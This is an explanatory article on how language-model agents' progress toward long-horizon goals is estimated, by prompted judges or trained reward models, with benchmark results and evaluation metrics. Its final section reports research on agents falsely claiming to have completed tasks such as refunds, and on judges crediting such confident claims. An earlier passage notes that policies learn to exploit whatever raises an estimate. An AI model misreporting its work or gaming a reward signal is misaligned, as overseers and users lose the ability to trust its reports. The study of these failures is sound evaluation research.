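# Progress and reward estimates from language models for long-horizon agents: zero-shot and supervised

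## What is a progress estimate, and why does a long-horizon agent need one?

A progress estimate is a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how close an agent is to finishing a task. The agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works in an environment such as a website, a simulated kitchen or a code repository. It takes an action, reads the environment's response, and then takes the next action. A long-horizon task requires many of these steps, and often nobody can check the result until the last one. Researchers get progress estimates either by prompting a general-purpose model to judge the unfinished attempt or by training a model on labelled attempts.

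### A goal in words and a reward at the end

The standard formal description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the available actions, a transition rule for which state follows each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For a language agent, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each action it might write next.

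Agents rarely see the whole state. A household robot at a counter, for example, cannot see inside a closed microwave. It gets only a partial view of the state, called an observation, which makes the process partially observable. Because a single observation is often too little to act on, *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole history of instruction, actions and observations in place of the state. The history of one attempt is called a trajectory, and the part of an unfinished trajectory seen so far is called a prefix.

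*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an expert's solution to the instruction "put a hot potato in diningtable" from AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The expert walks to a countertop and finds a potato, picks it up, walks to the microwave, heats it, walks to the dining table and puts it down. AlfWorld's own reward stays at 0 until the goal is met, however much of the work the agent has done, and then becomes 1. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) lists this all-or-nothing rule as the default for household tasks, puzzles and web navigation. A reward given only once, at the end, for success or failure is called an outcome reward.

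### Why that reward is a weak signal

Suppose a task has 20 required steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.8, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is 0.8^20, about 0.0115, or one attempt in 87. At 40 steps it is one in 7,500. A better agent has the same problem on longer tasks. At 95% per step, it succeeds at a 20-step task about 36% of the time, but at a 100-step task only about once in 170 attempts.

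This matters most in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy towards the actions that earned reward and so needs some attempts to earn more than others. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, samples a group of attempts at the same task and credits each one by how its outcome compares with the rest of the group. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1 in 87, about 91% of groups contain no success. Every attempt in those groups gets a reward of zero, so the agent learns nothing from them. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a task of n subproblems, each solved independently with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update shrinks as p^(n/2). In one of the paper's simulated tasks, observing a single success took more than 12 million samples.

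Assuming that one mistake is fatal understates the agent's odds in many environments, because the agent can recover, as when a web agent clicks the wrong button and goes back. But a second difficulty remains, called credit assignment. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the trouble of attributing a sparse final reward to the pivotal decisions behind it. Both successful and failed attempts often mix useful steps with wasted ones. An agent that heats the potato, carries it to the table and runs out of time before putting it down gets the same reward of 0 as one that spends the whole episode opening empty drawers.

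### Reward, value, advantage and progress

The reward is what the environment pays for a step. The value of a state, V(s), is the future reward the policy can expect from there; with an outcome reward of 0 or 1, that is simply the policy's chance of success. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same expectation once the agent has committed to action a. The advantage of the action is the difference:

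A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state.

Progress depends on the goal and not on the policy. Shen and colleagues express it as a distance-to-goal reward:

R(s, g) = 1 − distance(s, goal state)

In this formula, g is the goal in words, and the goal state describes what must be true of the world when the task is done. R reaches 1 when the current state matches the goal state. An estimator has to turn the instruction into a goal state (the potato is hot, the potato is on the dining table) and reconstruct the current state from observations that show only part of it. The distance between the two states can be measured by the number of steps remaining or the number of unmet conditions, and these give different values.

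The table below follows the potato through six steps. The rewards and step-count progress match the AlfWorld example of Shen and colleagues, who label an expert's steps with progress that rises evenly to 1. The values are invented for a mediocre policy that starts with a 30% chance of success in this kitchen. The last column shows the fraction of the two goal conditions that are met.

| Step | Reward | Value after the step | Advantage | Progress by steps done | Progress by conditions met |
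|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to countertop, see potato | 0 | 0.55 | +0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Take potato | 0 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Walk to microwave | 0 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Heat potato | 0 | 0.88 | +0.18 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Walk to dining table | 0 | 0.95 | +0.07 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Put potato down | 1 | 1.00 (task done) | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1 |

(The last value counts the reward just earned.)

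The walk to the microwave has a reward of 0, a value of 0.70 and an advantage of +0.10. Progress is 0.50 if measured by steps completed and 0 if measured by conditions met. Finding the potato is only a sixth of the steps and meets neither condition, yet it increases the chance of success the most, because the search was the hard part for this policy. If the agent instead carried the cold potato straight to the dining table, and succeeded from there only 20% of the time, the reward would still be 0 and the advantage would be −0.40, but a crude measure of how near the potato is to the table would go up. A stronger policy would have higher values in every row before the last, but the same numbers in the progress columns.

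Some papers use "progress" differently. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines the progress of a reasoning step as the change in the chance of a correct final answer, which is the advantage. Xi and colleagues also call the advantage "progress", and they call the action value "promise". The arguments are easier to follow if "progress" means closeness to the goal and the advantage is still called "advantage".

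Value predicts success, but measuring it directly requires running the policy many times from each state and counting the successes. A progress estimate requires only one judgement of a prefix against a goal, which is the main reason to use it instead. *TOPReward* (2026) describes recent robotics work as converging on progress as a useful proxy for value.

The proxy is least reliable when a task requires a detour. In an example from Xi and colleagues, an agent posting a comment on a website may first have to leave the page to log in. That step leads away from the target, but the task is impossible without it. Searching, inspecting and running tests can also help without visibly advancing the task. An agent looking for a potato, for example, rules out one location when it opens an empty cabinet. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that such actions are easy to misread as neutral or wasteful, and that step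 scores can confuse exploration with lack of progress.

The latest observation is not always enough to estimate progress. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat progress as a hidden state that depends on history. For example, when a robot has to move several objects, the first and second pick-ups look nearly identical but belong to different stages. They also distinguish progress from elapsed time, since a robot can spend a long time on a careful, important alignment or keep moving without achieving anything. Some of the methods they survey predict only the change across a step, or which of two states is further along, instead of an absolute score.

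### Outcome rewards and process reward models

An outcome reward comes from the environment or a checker. An outcome reward model is a trained substitute that reads a finished trajectory and predicts whether it succeeded. A process reward model scores the individual steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) traces the shift from outcome models to process models mainly through mathematical reasoning, where steps are usually judged by whether they are correct.

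Asking whether each step is correct works poorly for agents. Xi and colleagues argue that actions in agent tasks have no clear-cut correctness, and that a step's score should reflect how close the agent is to the goal and how much progress the step made. Fu and colleagues add that correctness may not track success. This concern also applies to mathematics, where every line of an attempted proof can be valid without leading to the result.

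Credit-assignment methods are also a remedy for a sparse reward. They distribute the final outcome over the steps afterwards, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, contrasts them with process reward models. The two can work together. For example, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds step scores from a general-purpose model, which it does not train, to an advantage computed from outcomes.

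### What an estimate is for

The simplest use is choosing among actions. The agent proposes several candidates, the estimator scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. Best-of-N selection applies the same procedure to whole attempts, sampling N of them and keeping the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters here, so adding 0.3 to every score would not change which one is chosen.

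An estimate can also guide a search over possible futures, using a world model that predicts the state or observation that will follow an action. The estimator scores these predictions, and a search algorithm concentrates on the branches with the best scores. In beam search, for example, the world model predicts the results of several actions from each kept state, the estimator scores them, and the algorithm keeps the top few and repeats. Because the estimator is scoring situations that have not happened, errors in the world model add to the estimator's own errors.

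The difference between value and advantage also matters in search. Setlur and colleagues give an example with two states and a beam too small to keep every candidate. An action taken from the better state lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while an action taken from the worse state raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks by action value alone keeps the result of the harmful action and drops the worse state, along with the helpful action. To address this, they score candidates by a mix of value and advantage.

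The third use is training, where the estimate supplies a reward during the attempt so that the agent can learn even from a failed trajectory. A common design rewards the increase in estimated progress from one step to the next, and potential-based shaping does this in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Training is probably the most demanding use, because the policy learns to do whatever raises the estimate. Fu and colleagues describe how, under a naive scheme, an attempt that collects many intermediate points but never reaches the goal can receive more reward than one that reaches it by another route.

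A score can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another. Zhang and colleagues point out that scores can produce a successful ranking even if their absolute values are meaningless, and that a reward may improve a policy without representing progress accurately.

### "Zero-shot" and "supervised"

A supervised predictor is a model trained on labelled trajectories to output rewards, values or progress. A zero-shot estimator scores progress without training on reward labels for the task or domain it is applied to. These definitions overlap because the term "zero-shot" entered this literature from two sources.

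In work on language models, "zero-shot" describes a way of prompting. Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), where they use the term for a model that receives an instruction in natural language, with no worked examples and no change to its weights. They warned that "zero-shot transfer" was potentially ambiguous. They also left open whether a prompted model learns a task on the spot or recognises something from its training text, so a zero-shot task may not be new to the model.

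In reinforcement learning, "zero-shot" describes transfer. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) apply the term to a policy that is trained in some environments and then used in different ones, with no further training and no data from them. By that standard, a critic (a model that scores states or actions) can learn from many labels and still count as zero-shot, provided the labels came from environments other than the ones where it is used.

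Both usages of "zero-shot" now appear in the same papers. Shen and colleagues compare their method with VLWM-critic, a scorer trained on trajectories from outside their benchmark. They mark it as zero-shot in their results table but list it among the supervised approaches in their text. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) call prompted vision-language models zero-shot estimators, but also claim zero-shot failure detection for their own reward model, which they trained on over a million trajectories. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "zero-shot" only for a prompted model with its original weights, and call new tasks for their trained model "held-out". The least confusing description of a critic that has learned from labels elsewhere is a supervised predictor working out of domain, meaning in an environment or task family absent from its training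 data.

A supervised predictor can learn what progress looks like in its own domain, but it requires collected trajectories and training, a burden that *D&A* (2026) stresses for robots. It may also learn patterns that hold only in that domain. A prompted model needs no labels and can be applied to a new task by changing the prompt, but its scores have not been fitted to that task and may need correction before they can serve as rewards.

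## How is the accuracy of a progress estimate measured?

Researchers check a progress estimate by comparing it with a correct value. An environment that gives a reward only at the end doesn't provide this value for earlier steps, so Shen and colleagues built RewardPrediction, a benchmark of 2,454 trajectories from five text environments with a progress label on every step. The trajectories come in pairs, one success and one failure.

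| Environment | Pairs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 336 | Household chores |
| WebShop | 300 | Finding and buying a product that fits a description |
| BlocksWorld | 250 | Restacking coloured blocks into a given arrangement |
| ScienceWorld | 191 | Science experiments in a building with several rooms |
| TextWorld | 150 | Cooking and treasure-hunting adventures |

The successes are expert solutions, which in WebShop are recordings of human shoppers. If the expert needs T steps, step t has the label t/T. Shen and colleagues then pad the solution with up to three random actions at the start and end. Each added step is labeled with the reward the environment gives, which is typically 0 before the expert begins. The failures come from a program that picks actions at random, and their label is normally 0 at every step.

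In the hot-potato task, the expert's six steps are therefore labeled 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1.00. The random action that follows, a walk to the toaster, is also labeled 1.00 because the task is still done. In the paired failure, the agent visits a stove burner, a cabinet and a drawer, opens the drawer, finds nothing, tries another cabinet and ends at the toaster. All seven of its steps are labeled 0.

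The published ScienceWorld examples follow a different rule. Their labels appear to track the environment's own score, which runs from 0 to 100. In a task to move a living thing to a yellow box, the label jumps from 0.17 to 0.67 when the agent focuses on a baby wolf, then stays at 0.75 while the agent carries the wolf through several rooms. In the paired failure, opening a door is worth 0.08. A label of 0.5 therefore means half of the expert's steps in AlfWorld but half of the environment's points in ScienceWorld, and the benchmark's overall score averages the two.

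### The EPIC distance

A more direct test would be to train an agent on the estimates and see whether it succeeds. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) argues that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead, because training can fail even when the reward is right and succeed when it is wrong. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, so nobody notices the error until A is unavailable and the agent picks C over B.

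Their alternative is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which compares two reward functions without training anything. On RewardPrediction, it compares the estimates with the labels:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the labels. It is 1 when they lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

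In a made-up example, a successful run has the labels 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, and an estimator outputs 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The labels differ from their mean by −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375, and the estimates differ from theirs by −0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.35. The products of the paired differences add up to 0.25. The squared differences add up to 0.3125 for the labels and 0.25 for the estimates. So ρ = 0.25 / √(0.3125 × 0.25), or about 0.89, and D is about 0.23.

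To read a published distance, it helps to convert it back with ρ = 1 − 2D²:

| D | Correlation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Perfect agreement, up to scale and shift |
| 0.297 | 0.82 | StateFactory, the zero-shot method of Shen and colleagues |
| 0.540 | 0.42 | A baseline that equates progress with time (step number divided by trajectory length) |
| 0.707 | 0 | No linear relation |
| 1 | −1 | Exactly the wrong way round |

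Percentage improvements in D are easy to misread. StateFactory's D is 8% lower than the best prompted judge's in the comparison, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from 0.79 to 0.82.

The distance ignores scale and shift. If the estimator above halved all its outputs and added 0.3, D would still be 0.23, and an estimator that never goes above 0.7, even on a finished task, can have a D of 0. Gleave and colleagues designed it this way because rescaling or shifting a reward does not change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping does not either, so the full EPIC distance removes that too, by first converting each reward to a standard form:

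C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

In this formula, s and s′ are the states before and after action a, γ is the discount on later rewards, and E averages over randomly drawn states and actions, which are written in capitals. If the reward depends only on the state reached, as a progress score does, the two terms with γ cancel and the remaining average is a constant. Adding a constant does not change a correlation, so the plain formula is enough. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same simplification for tasks with a goal state.

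The full EPIC distance cannot measure how good an estimate is as a shaping potential, because it cancels out good and useless potentials alike, even though a good one may speed up learning far more. RewardPrediction avoids this by comparing the scores themselves.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance D limits the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ), where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and K is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy visits a transition more often than the sample does. If one of those policies reaches transitions that the sample lacks, no finite K exists and the bound guarantees nothing.

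This concern applies to RewardPrediction, which covers only expert and random behaviour. An agent that learns to exploit an error in the estimates will probably reach states that neither an expert nor a random program visits. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines the general problem of comparing rewards when the sample covers few transitions.

### Weak points of the benchmark

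The correlation is undefined for a failed trajectory whose labels are all 0, because the labels don't vary and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Shen and colleagues appear to avoid this by pooling the steps of successes and failures before computing the correlation. If they scored each trajectory separately and counted undefined cases as zero correlation, the failures would keep every average above 0.35, but several of the published scores are below 0.2.

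The hot-potato pair supports the same conclusion. The table applies the formula to four invented estimators, first on the seven steps of the successful attempt and then on all fourteen steps.

| Estimator | D, success only | D, both pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the labels exactly | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction of goal conditions met (potato hot, potato on table) | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 1 at every step of the success, 0 at every step of the failure | undefined | 0.29 |
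| Step number divided by trajectory length | 0.08 | 0.55 |

The last row is the time baseline. It is almost perfect on the successful run alone, but its distance rises to 0.55 when the failed run is included. This is close to the 0.532 that Shen and colleagues report for the same baseline on AlfWorld.

The third row is more troubling because its estimator separates successes from failures but has no information about progress within an attempt. Its distance is still 0.29, about the same as StateFactory's 0.285 on AlfWorld, though with longer trajectories it would be nearer 0.34. StateFactory compares the states of objects with the goal, but a pooled D does not show this difference between the two estimators. A separate score for the successes would help to distinguish them.

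The correlation is also undefined when an estimator gives every step the same score. A supervised model trained only on WebShop has the same D, 0.707, in AlfWorld, BlocksWorld and TextWorld, which suggests that Shen and colleagues treat the correlation as zero in such cases.

The estimator in the second row of the table counts the goal conditions met, which is a reasonable definition of progress, and it counts them without error. It still gets a distance of 0.21 because the labels assume equal steps and so also credit walking to the microwave. In one successful WebShop episode, the shopper opens the page of a suitable pasta (0.40), reads its description (0.60), goes back to the product page (0.80) and buys it (1.00). The product page's label is twice as high on the second visit. Some increase makes sense because the shopper has learned something in between, but the size of the increase depends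 only on the number of clicks. If the shopper had skipped the description, the label for the first visit would have been 0.67.

The failures are probably too easy to recognise. A random program in a kitchen rarely touches the potato, and Shen and colleagues discard any random trajectory that matches part of an expert's solution, because a random action that happens to help should not be labelled 0. But this also removes many of the attempts that get halfway and then go wrong, which users of progress estimates most need to identify.

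By contrast, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people judge the steps of real tool-using agents in *AgentProcessBench* and found that between 25% and 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct, depending on the source of the tasks.

### Other measures

Pairwise step accuracy is the share of cases in which an estimator prefers a correct next action to a plausible wrong one. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures it on 984 cases from agents that call software tools. Each case contains the history so far and the two candidate actions, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

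The wrong actions come from two sources. In the first, a model proposes the next action after a correct history, and its proposal is used as the wrong action if it differs from the reference. In the second, a model attempts the whole task and fails, and another model finds the first mistake and writes a correction. Both methods can produce bad labels, since an action that differs from the reference may also be right, so three language models check every pair. On a sample of 100 pairs, their verdicts matched human judgement 96% of the time.

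Li and colleagues report that many open models and general process reward models struggle to exceed 55% on these near-misses. But the measure counts only which action scores higher, so a preference of 0.51 over 0.50 counts as much as one of 0.9 over 0.1. It also does not show whether scores from different steps are comparable.

Another common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which tests how well a score predicts final success. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ARCHER* (2026), a work on reasoning in small language models, uses AUROC to test how well the reward scores of trajectories separate correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC requires only outcome labels, not step labels. The time baseline gets 0.5 because its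 estimate is 1 at the end of every attempt, so every pair ties.

The same kind of check can screen rewards before training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code for simulated robots. One of them, CARD, trains on a new reward only if that reward ranks stored successes above stored failures.

However, a correct progress estimate gives a high score to an attempt that runs out of time one step before the end, which lowers the AUROC because the attempt counts as a failure. It also makes sense to compare attempts at the same stage or after they finish, because an attempt that eventually succeeds should have a lower progress score after two steps than a failed attempt has near its end.

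Rank correlation with time requires the least data. A researcher takes expert demonstrations, scores every step and checks whether the scores rise in the order in which the steps occurred. Spearman's version computes the ordinary correlation on ranks instead of raw values. Kendall's version counts pairs of steps:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all ordered pairs)

In the invented example of a successful four-step run, the outputs 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 put five of the six pairs of steps in the right order and one in the wrong order, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation is 0.8.

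Correlation with time gives the time baseline a perfect score, whatever the agent does. If the agent drops an object it needs or undoes an earlier step, a good estimate falls, which lowers its correlation with time. The measure is therefore informative only on demonstrations that move steadily towards the goal, and even there it cannot show whether the estimator would notice a failure.

A physical scale is a better reference than time, but websites and code repositories have no comparable scale. *EchoACE* (2026), a model for guiding ultrasound scans of the heart, derives a progress signal from the difference between the current image and the target image. Its evaluation uses both rank correlations to compare this signal with the physical distance for 65,520 pairs of images.

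### Which measure fits which use

To choose its next action, an agent needs an estimator that can correctly rank a few candidates in the same situation. Pairwise step accuracy measures this ability directly, while a low EPIC distance is weaker evidence of it. The estimator in the third row of the table has a distance of 0.29, but it would give every candidate in a promising attempt a score of 1, so the agent would have to pick at random.

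Best-of-N selection also needs only the right order, but among whole attempts, so AUROC is the closer match. It should be computed over attempts at the same task, because an estimator that scores easy tasks high and hard tasks low can have a high AUROC over a mixed set even if it cannot rank attempts at the same task. A search over possible futures is more demanding, because it compares states on different branches and at different depths, and the scores must be comparable across all of them.

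Training depends on the differences between scores as well as their order. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward method for agents that operate a computer, uses a GRPO-style algorithm. In the step-level variant, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose three attempts have made true progress of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. These become about −0.86, −0.54 and +1.40, so training discourages the first two attempts and reinforces the third. If an estimator scores the attempts 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 instead, the order is still right, but the results are −1.40, +0.54 and +0.86, so training also reinforces the second attempt. This estimator would get a perfect score on any rank-based measure, but its EPIC distance is 0.38.

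Some uses also depend on the absolute values, which neither rank measures nor EPIC tests. An agent that stops when its estimated progress passes 0.95 needs an estimator that passes 0.95 when the task is done. Scale also matters when a designer adds the estimate to another reward. The step-level variant of *SeekJudge* multiplies each step score by 2 before adding it to the reward for the whole trajectory, and the right multiplier depends on how widely the scores vary.

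Evidence is mixed on whether a smaller EPIC distance leads to a better-trained agent. Gleave and colleagues found that the distance predicted training success in their experiments. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports no such link for reward code written by language models. The rank correlation between a reward's distance from the benchmark's own reward and the trained policy's score was −0.08 across ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 across four simulated locomotion and control tasks. On individual tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.4 to +0.4.

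The rewards in that comparison were already much closer to the benchmark's reward than random rewards were. On the robot-arm tasks, their distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The sample also came only from competent policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage. A large distance may therefore still be a useful sign that a reward is bad, but among rewards that are already fairly close, a difference of a few hundredths is poor evidence about which will train the better agent.

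## How well does a prompted language model judge progress?

The simplest zero-shot estimator is a general-purpose language model with a prompt, usually known as an LLM judge. Shen and colleagues run one on RewardPrediction in four steps:

1. After each action, a program gathers the task description and the full log of actions and observations so far.
2. It inserts both into a prompt that asks for the agent's progress as a whole number from 0 to 100.
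3. The model replies with the number in a fixed format, and the program rescales it to between 0 and 1.
4. After the next action, the program extends the log and asks again. The model does not see its earlier scores.

The label after the third action in the hot-potato task is 0.50. To estimate progress close to that, the judge has to infer from the log that the potato is still cold and that the agent must next heat it and then carry it to the dining table.

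The sampling temperature is close to zero, so the same prompt gives almost the same score every time. The context window is 8,192 tokens, which is long enough for these short text tasks but would be too short for many web or coding runs.

### Other ways to ask

The model can score progress immediately or reason first. Shen and colleagues get immediate scores by forbidding any analysis and telling the model to rely on its intuition. To get reasoned scores, they ask it to review the history before scoring.

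The judge can also keep a running summary of the state of the world and update it after each action. It then doesn't have to reconstruct the state every time, but a mistake in the summary can carry over into every later score.

A designer can ask the judge about a single step instead of the whole state, or show it two attempts and ask which is better. A comparison avoids choosing a number, but it doesn't show how much better one attempt is. Judges may also favour whichever attempt comes first, so *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark of paired trajectories, includes a test with the order swapped.

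A checklist of subgoals breaks the judgment of progress into smaller questions. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the judge identifies which subgoal each step targets and whether the agent has completed that subgoal. The share of completed subgoals can serve as the progress estimate. The checklist may come from the instruction or from records of earlier attempts.

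### Does reasoning help?

The table gives the EPIC distances that Shen and colleagues report for two judges, each with two amounts of reasoning. Lower is better.

| Judge | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 0.395 | 0.542 | 0.403 | 0.466 | 0.316 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.211 | 0.349 |
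| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.368 | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.324 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |

Reasoning raises Qwen3-14B's overall correlation with the labels from about 0.64 to 0.76. The gain is largest in ScienceWorld, where the model's answers without reasoning are worse than the time baseline, whose distance is 0.508.

Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium changes almost nothing. But this model reasons at both settings, so the two comparisons test different things. Together they suggest that some reasoning matters a lot and that more adds little on tasks this short. The evidence is weak because each comparison uses only one model.

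On computer-use tasks, extra effort does seem to be worthwhile. *OSWorld-Pro* compares three sizes of GPT-5.6, which from largest to smallest are Sol, Terra and Luna. Terra at maximum effort slightly outperforms Sol at medium effort and costs 22% less. Luna at maximum effort roughly matches Terra at low effort at a sixth of the cost.

### Why the scores are coarse and unstable

Shen and colleagues read the judges' reasoning and found that the models infer the goal and the current state again at each step. They call the resulting scores "discrete and volatile". A judge that writes a number as text will tend to choose from a few familiar values, such as 25, 50 and 75. It may also divide the task differently each time. If it counts four subgoals after one action and five after the next, the score for two completed subgoals falls from 50 to 40, even though the agent has lost no progress. A temperature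 near zero does not prevent this, because the prompt changes with every action.

Most of the measured error must come from wrong scores rather than coarse ones. Rounding the correct labels of the hot-potato pair to 0, 0.5 or 1 gives a pooled distance of only 0.11, while gpt-oss-20b's distance on AlfWorld is 0.37. Coarse scores do more harm when an agent uses them to choose its next action, because they produce ties.

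The judges do best in TextWorld, where gpt-oss-20b's distance of 0.115 corresponds to a correlation of 0.97. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' resemblance to checklists. If the instruction is to take a keycard, unlock a safe and put a shoe on the table, each event in the log marks one item as done, so the judge only has to count the completed items.

They make a similar argument for BlocksWorld, where a judge can work backwards from the final arrangement, but the results support it less well. gpt-oss-20b does about as well there as in AlfWorld, and Qwen3-14B with reasoning does worse there than in any of the other four environments. The judge compares well in BlocksWorld mainly because other methods do poorly there. StateFactory, for example, has a distance of 0.427.

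### How well do judges agree with people?

RewardPrediction's labels come from a formula. AgentProcessBench, which Fan and colleagues released in March 2026, has human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories. The trajectories come from five models attempting the same 200 tasks, divided equally among four sources:

- HotpotQA, questions that require combining facts from several documents
- GAIA, research questions that require web tools and files
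- BFCL, requests that the agent fulfils by calling software functions
- τ²-bench, customer-service conversations with a simulated user

A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. A web request to a valid address gets 0 if it returns an error. Repeating a failed action without changing anything important usually gets −1.

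An error also affects the labels of later steps. If an agent misreads a date and then searches for flights on the wrong day, the searches are labeled −1 too, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something that doesn't depend on it. This makes the labels more consistent, but a judge that misses one error can get a whole series of steps wrong.

The annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and they had to pass a test. Two of them labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767). They settled their disagreements by discussion.

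The annotators could also see official solutions and labels from three language models, which might have influenced them. They were clearly not just copying the models, though, because their final labels matched the models' labels only 67% to 72% of the time. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 model configurations with the same prompt. They measured step accuracy, the share of steps where the judge's label matches the human one, and first-error accuracy, the share of trajectories where the judge finds the same first mistake or correctly finds none. The table shows some of these configurations.

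| Judge | Step accuracy (%) | First-error accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |
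| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |

As a baseline, a judge that marked every step as correct would have a step accuracy of about 63%, based on the published label shares and trajectory lengths. Eight of the 20 configurations, all Qwen3 or Llama 3 models, score lower. Even the best judge misses or misplaces the first error in about a third of trajectories.

Reasoning helps most models here too, adding 6.1 points of step accuracy for Qwen3-8B. But GPT-5.2's chat version beats its thinking version on average, with a larger gap on the function-calling tasks (71.6% to 64.9%). Fan and colleagues suspect that the chat version is better adapted to multi-turn dialogue.

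The most common error, made by both the best closed model and the best open one, is giving +1 too often, often to neutral steps. It may not be clear whether a search was useful until later, when the agent either uses the result or doesn't. Judges also overlook small factual errors in long texts, repeated actions that have already failed, and badly formed tool calls. Sometimes they mark a correct step as wrong based on a rule that does not exist.

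The judge is less accurate on long trajectories. On the longest quarter in each source, step accuracy falls by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. The judge also has the advantage of receiving the complete trajectory, which would not be available during a live task. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore what happened later, but the judge may not follow it.

### What judges credit by mistake

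An agent's own account of its work can mislead a judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied cases where a customer-service agent announces that it has issued a refund or changed a booking, but the database shows that it hasn't. Five judges tried to separate these false successes from real ones using five prompts, including a checklist, a step-by-step review and a version without the agent's closing message. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

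Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 0.640, without the closing message. With the message it scored 0.576, and adding the checklist did not change that score. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, so missing information about the goal was not the main problem.

Among failed attempts, three of the judges rated those that ended confidently 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those where the agent admitted failure. Part of this gap may be legitimate, since an agent that claims success may have got further than one that gives up. But the gap is large enough to matter if a policy trains on the scores, because an agent can write confidently without making more progress.

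Judges may also mistake activity for progress. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, Advani gave the judges only the list of software calls. He concluded that they treated longer and more complex sequences as evidence of completion, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. Reminding them that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.394 to 0.537, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.368 to 0.274.

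The AppWorld test is harder to interpret than the first. All 200 attempts had failed, and the AUROC measures whether the judge gives worse ratings to those that falsely claimed success. A judge that rejected every attempt with equal confidence would score 0.5, so results near 0.5 are not evidence of bad judgement. Results well below 0.5 suggest that the judge favours attempts that falsely claimed success.

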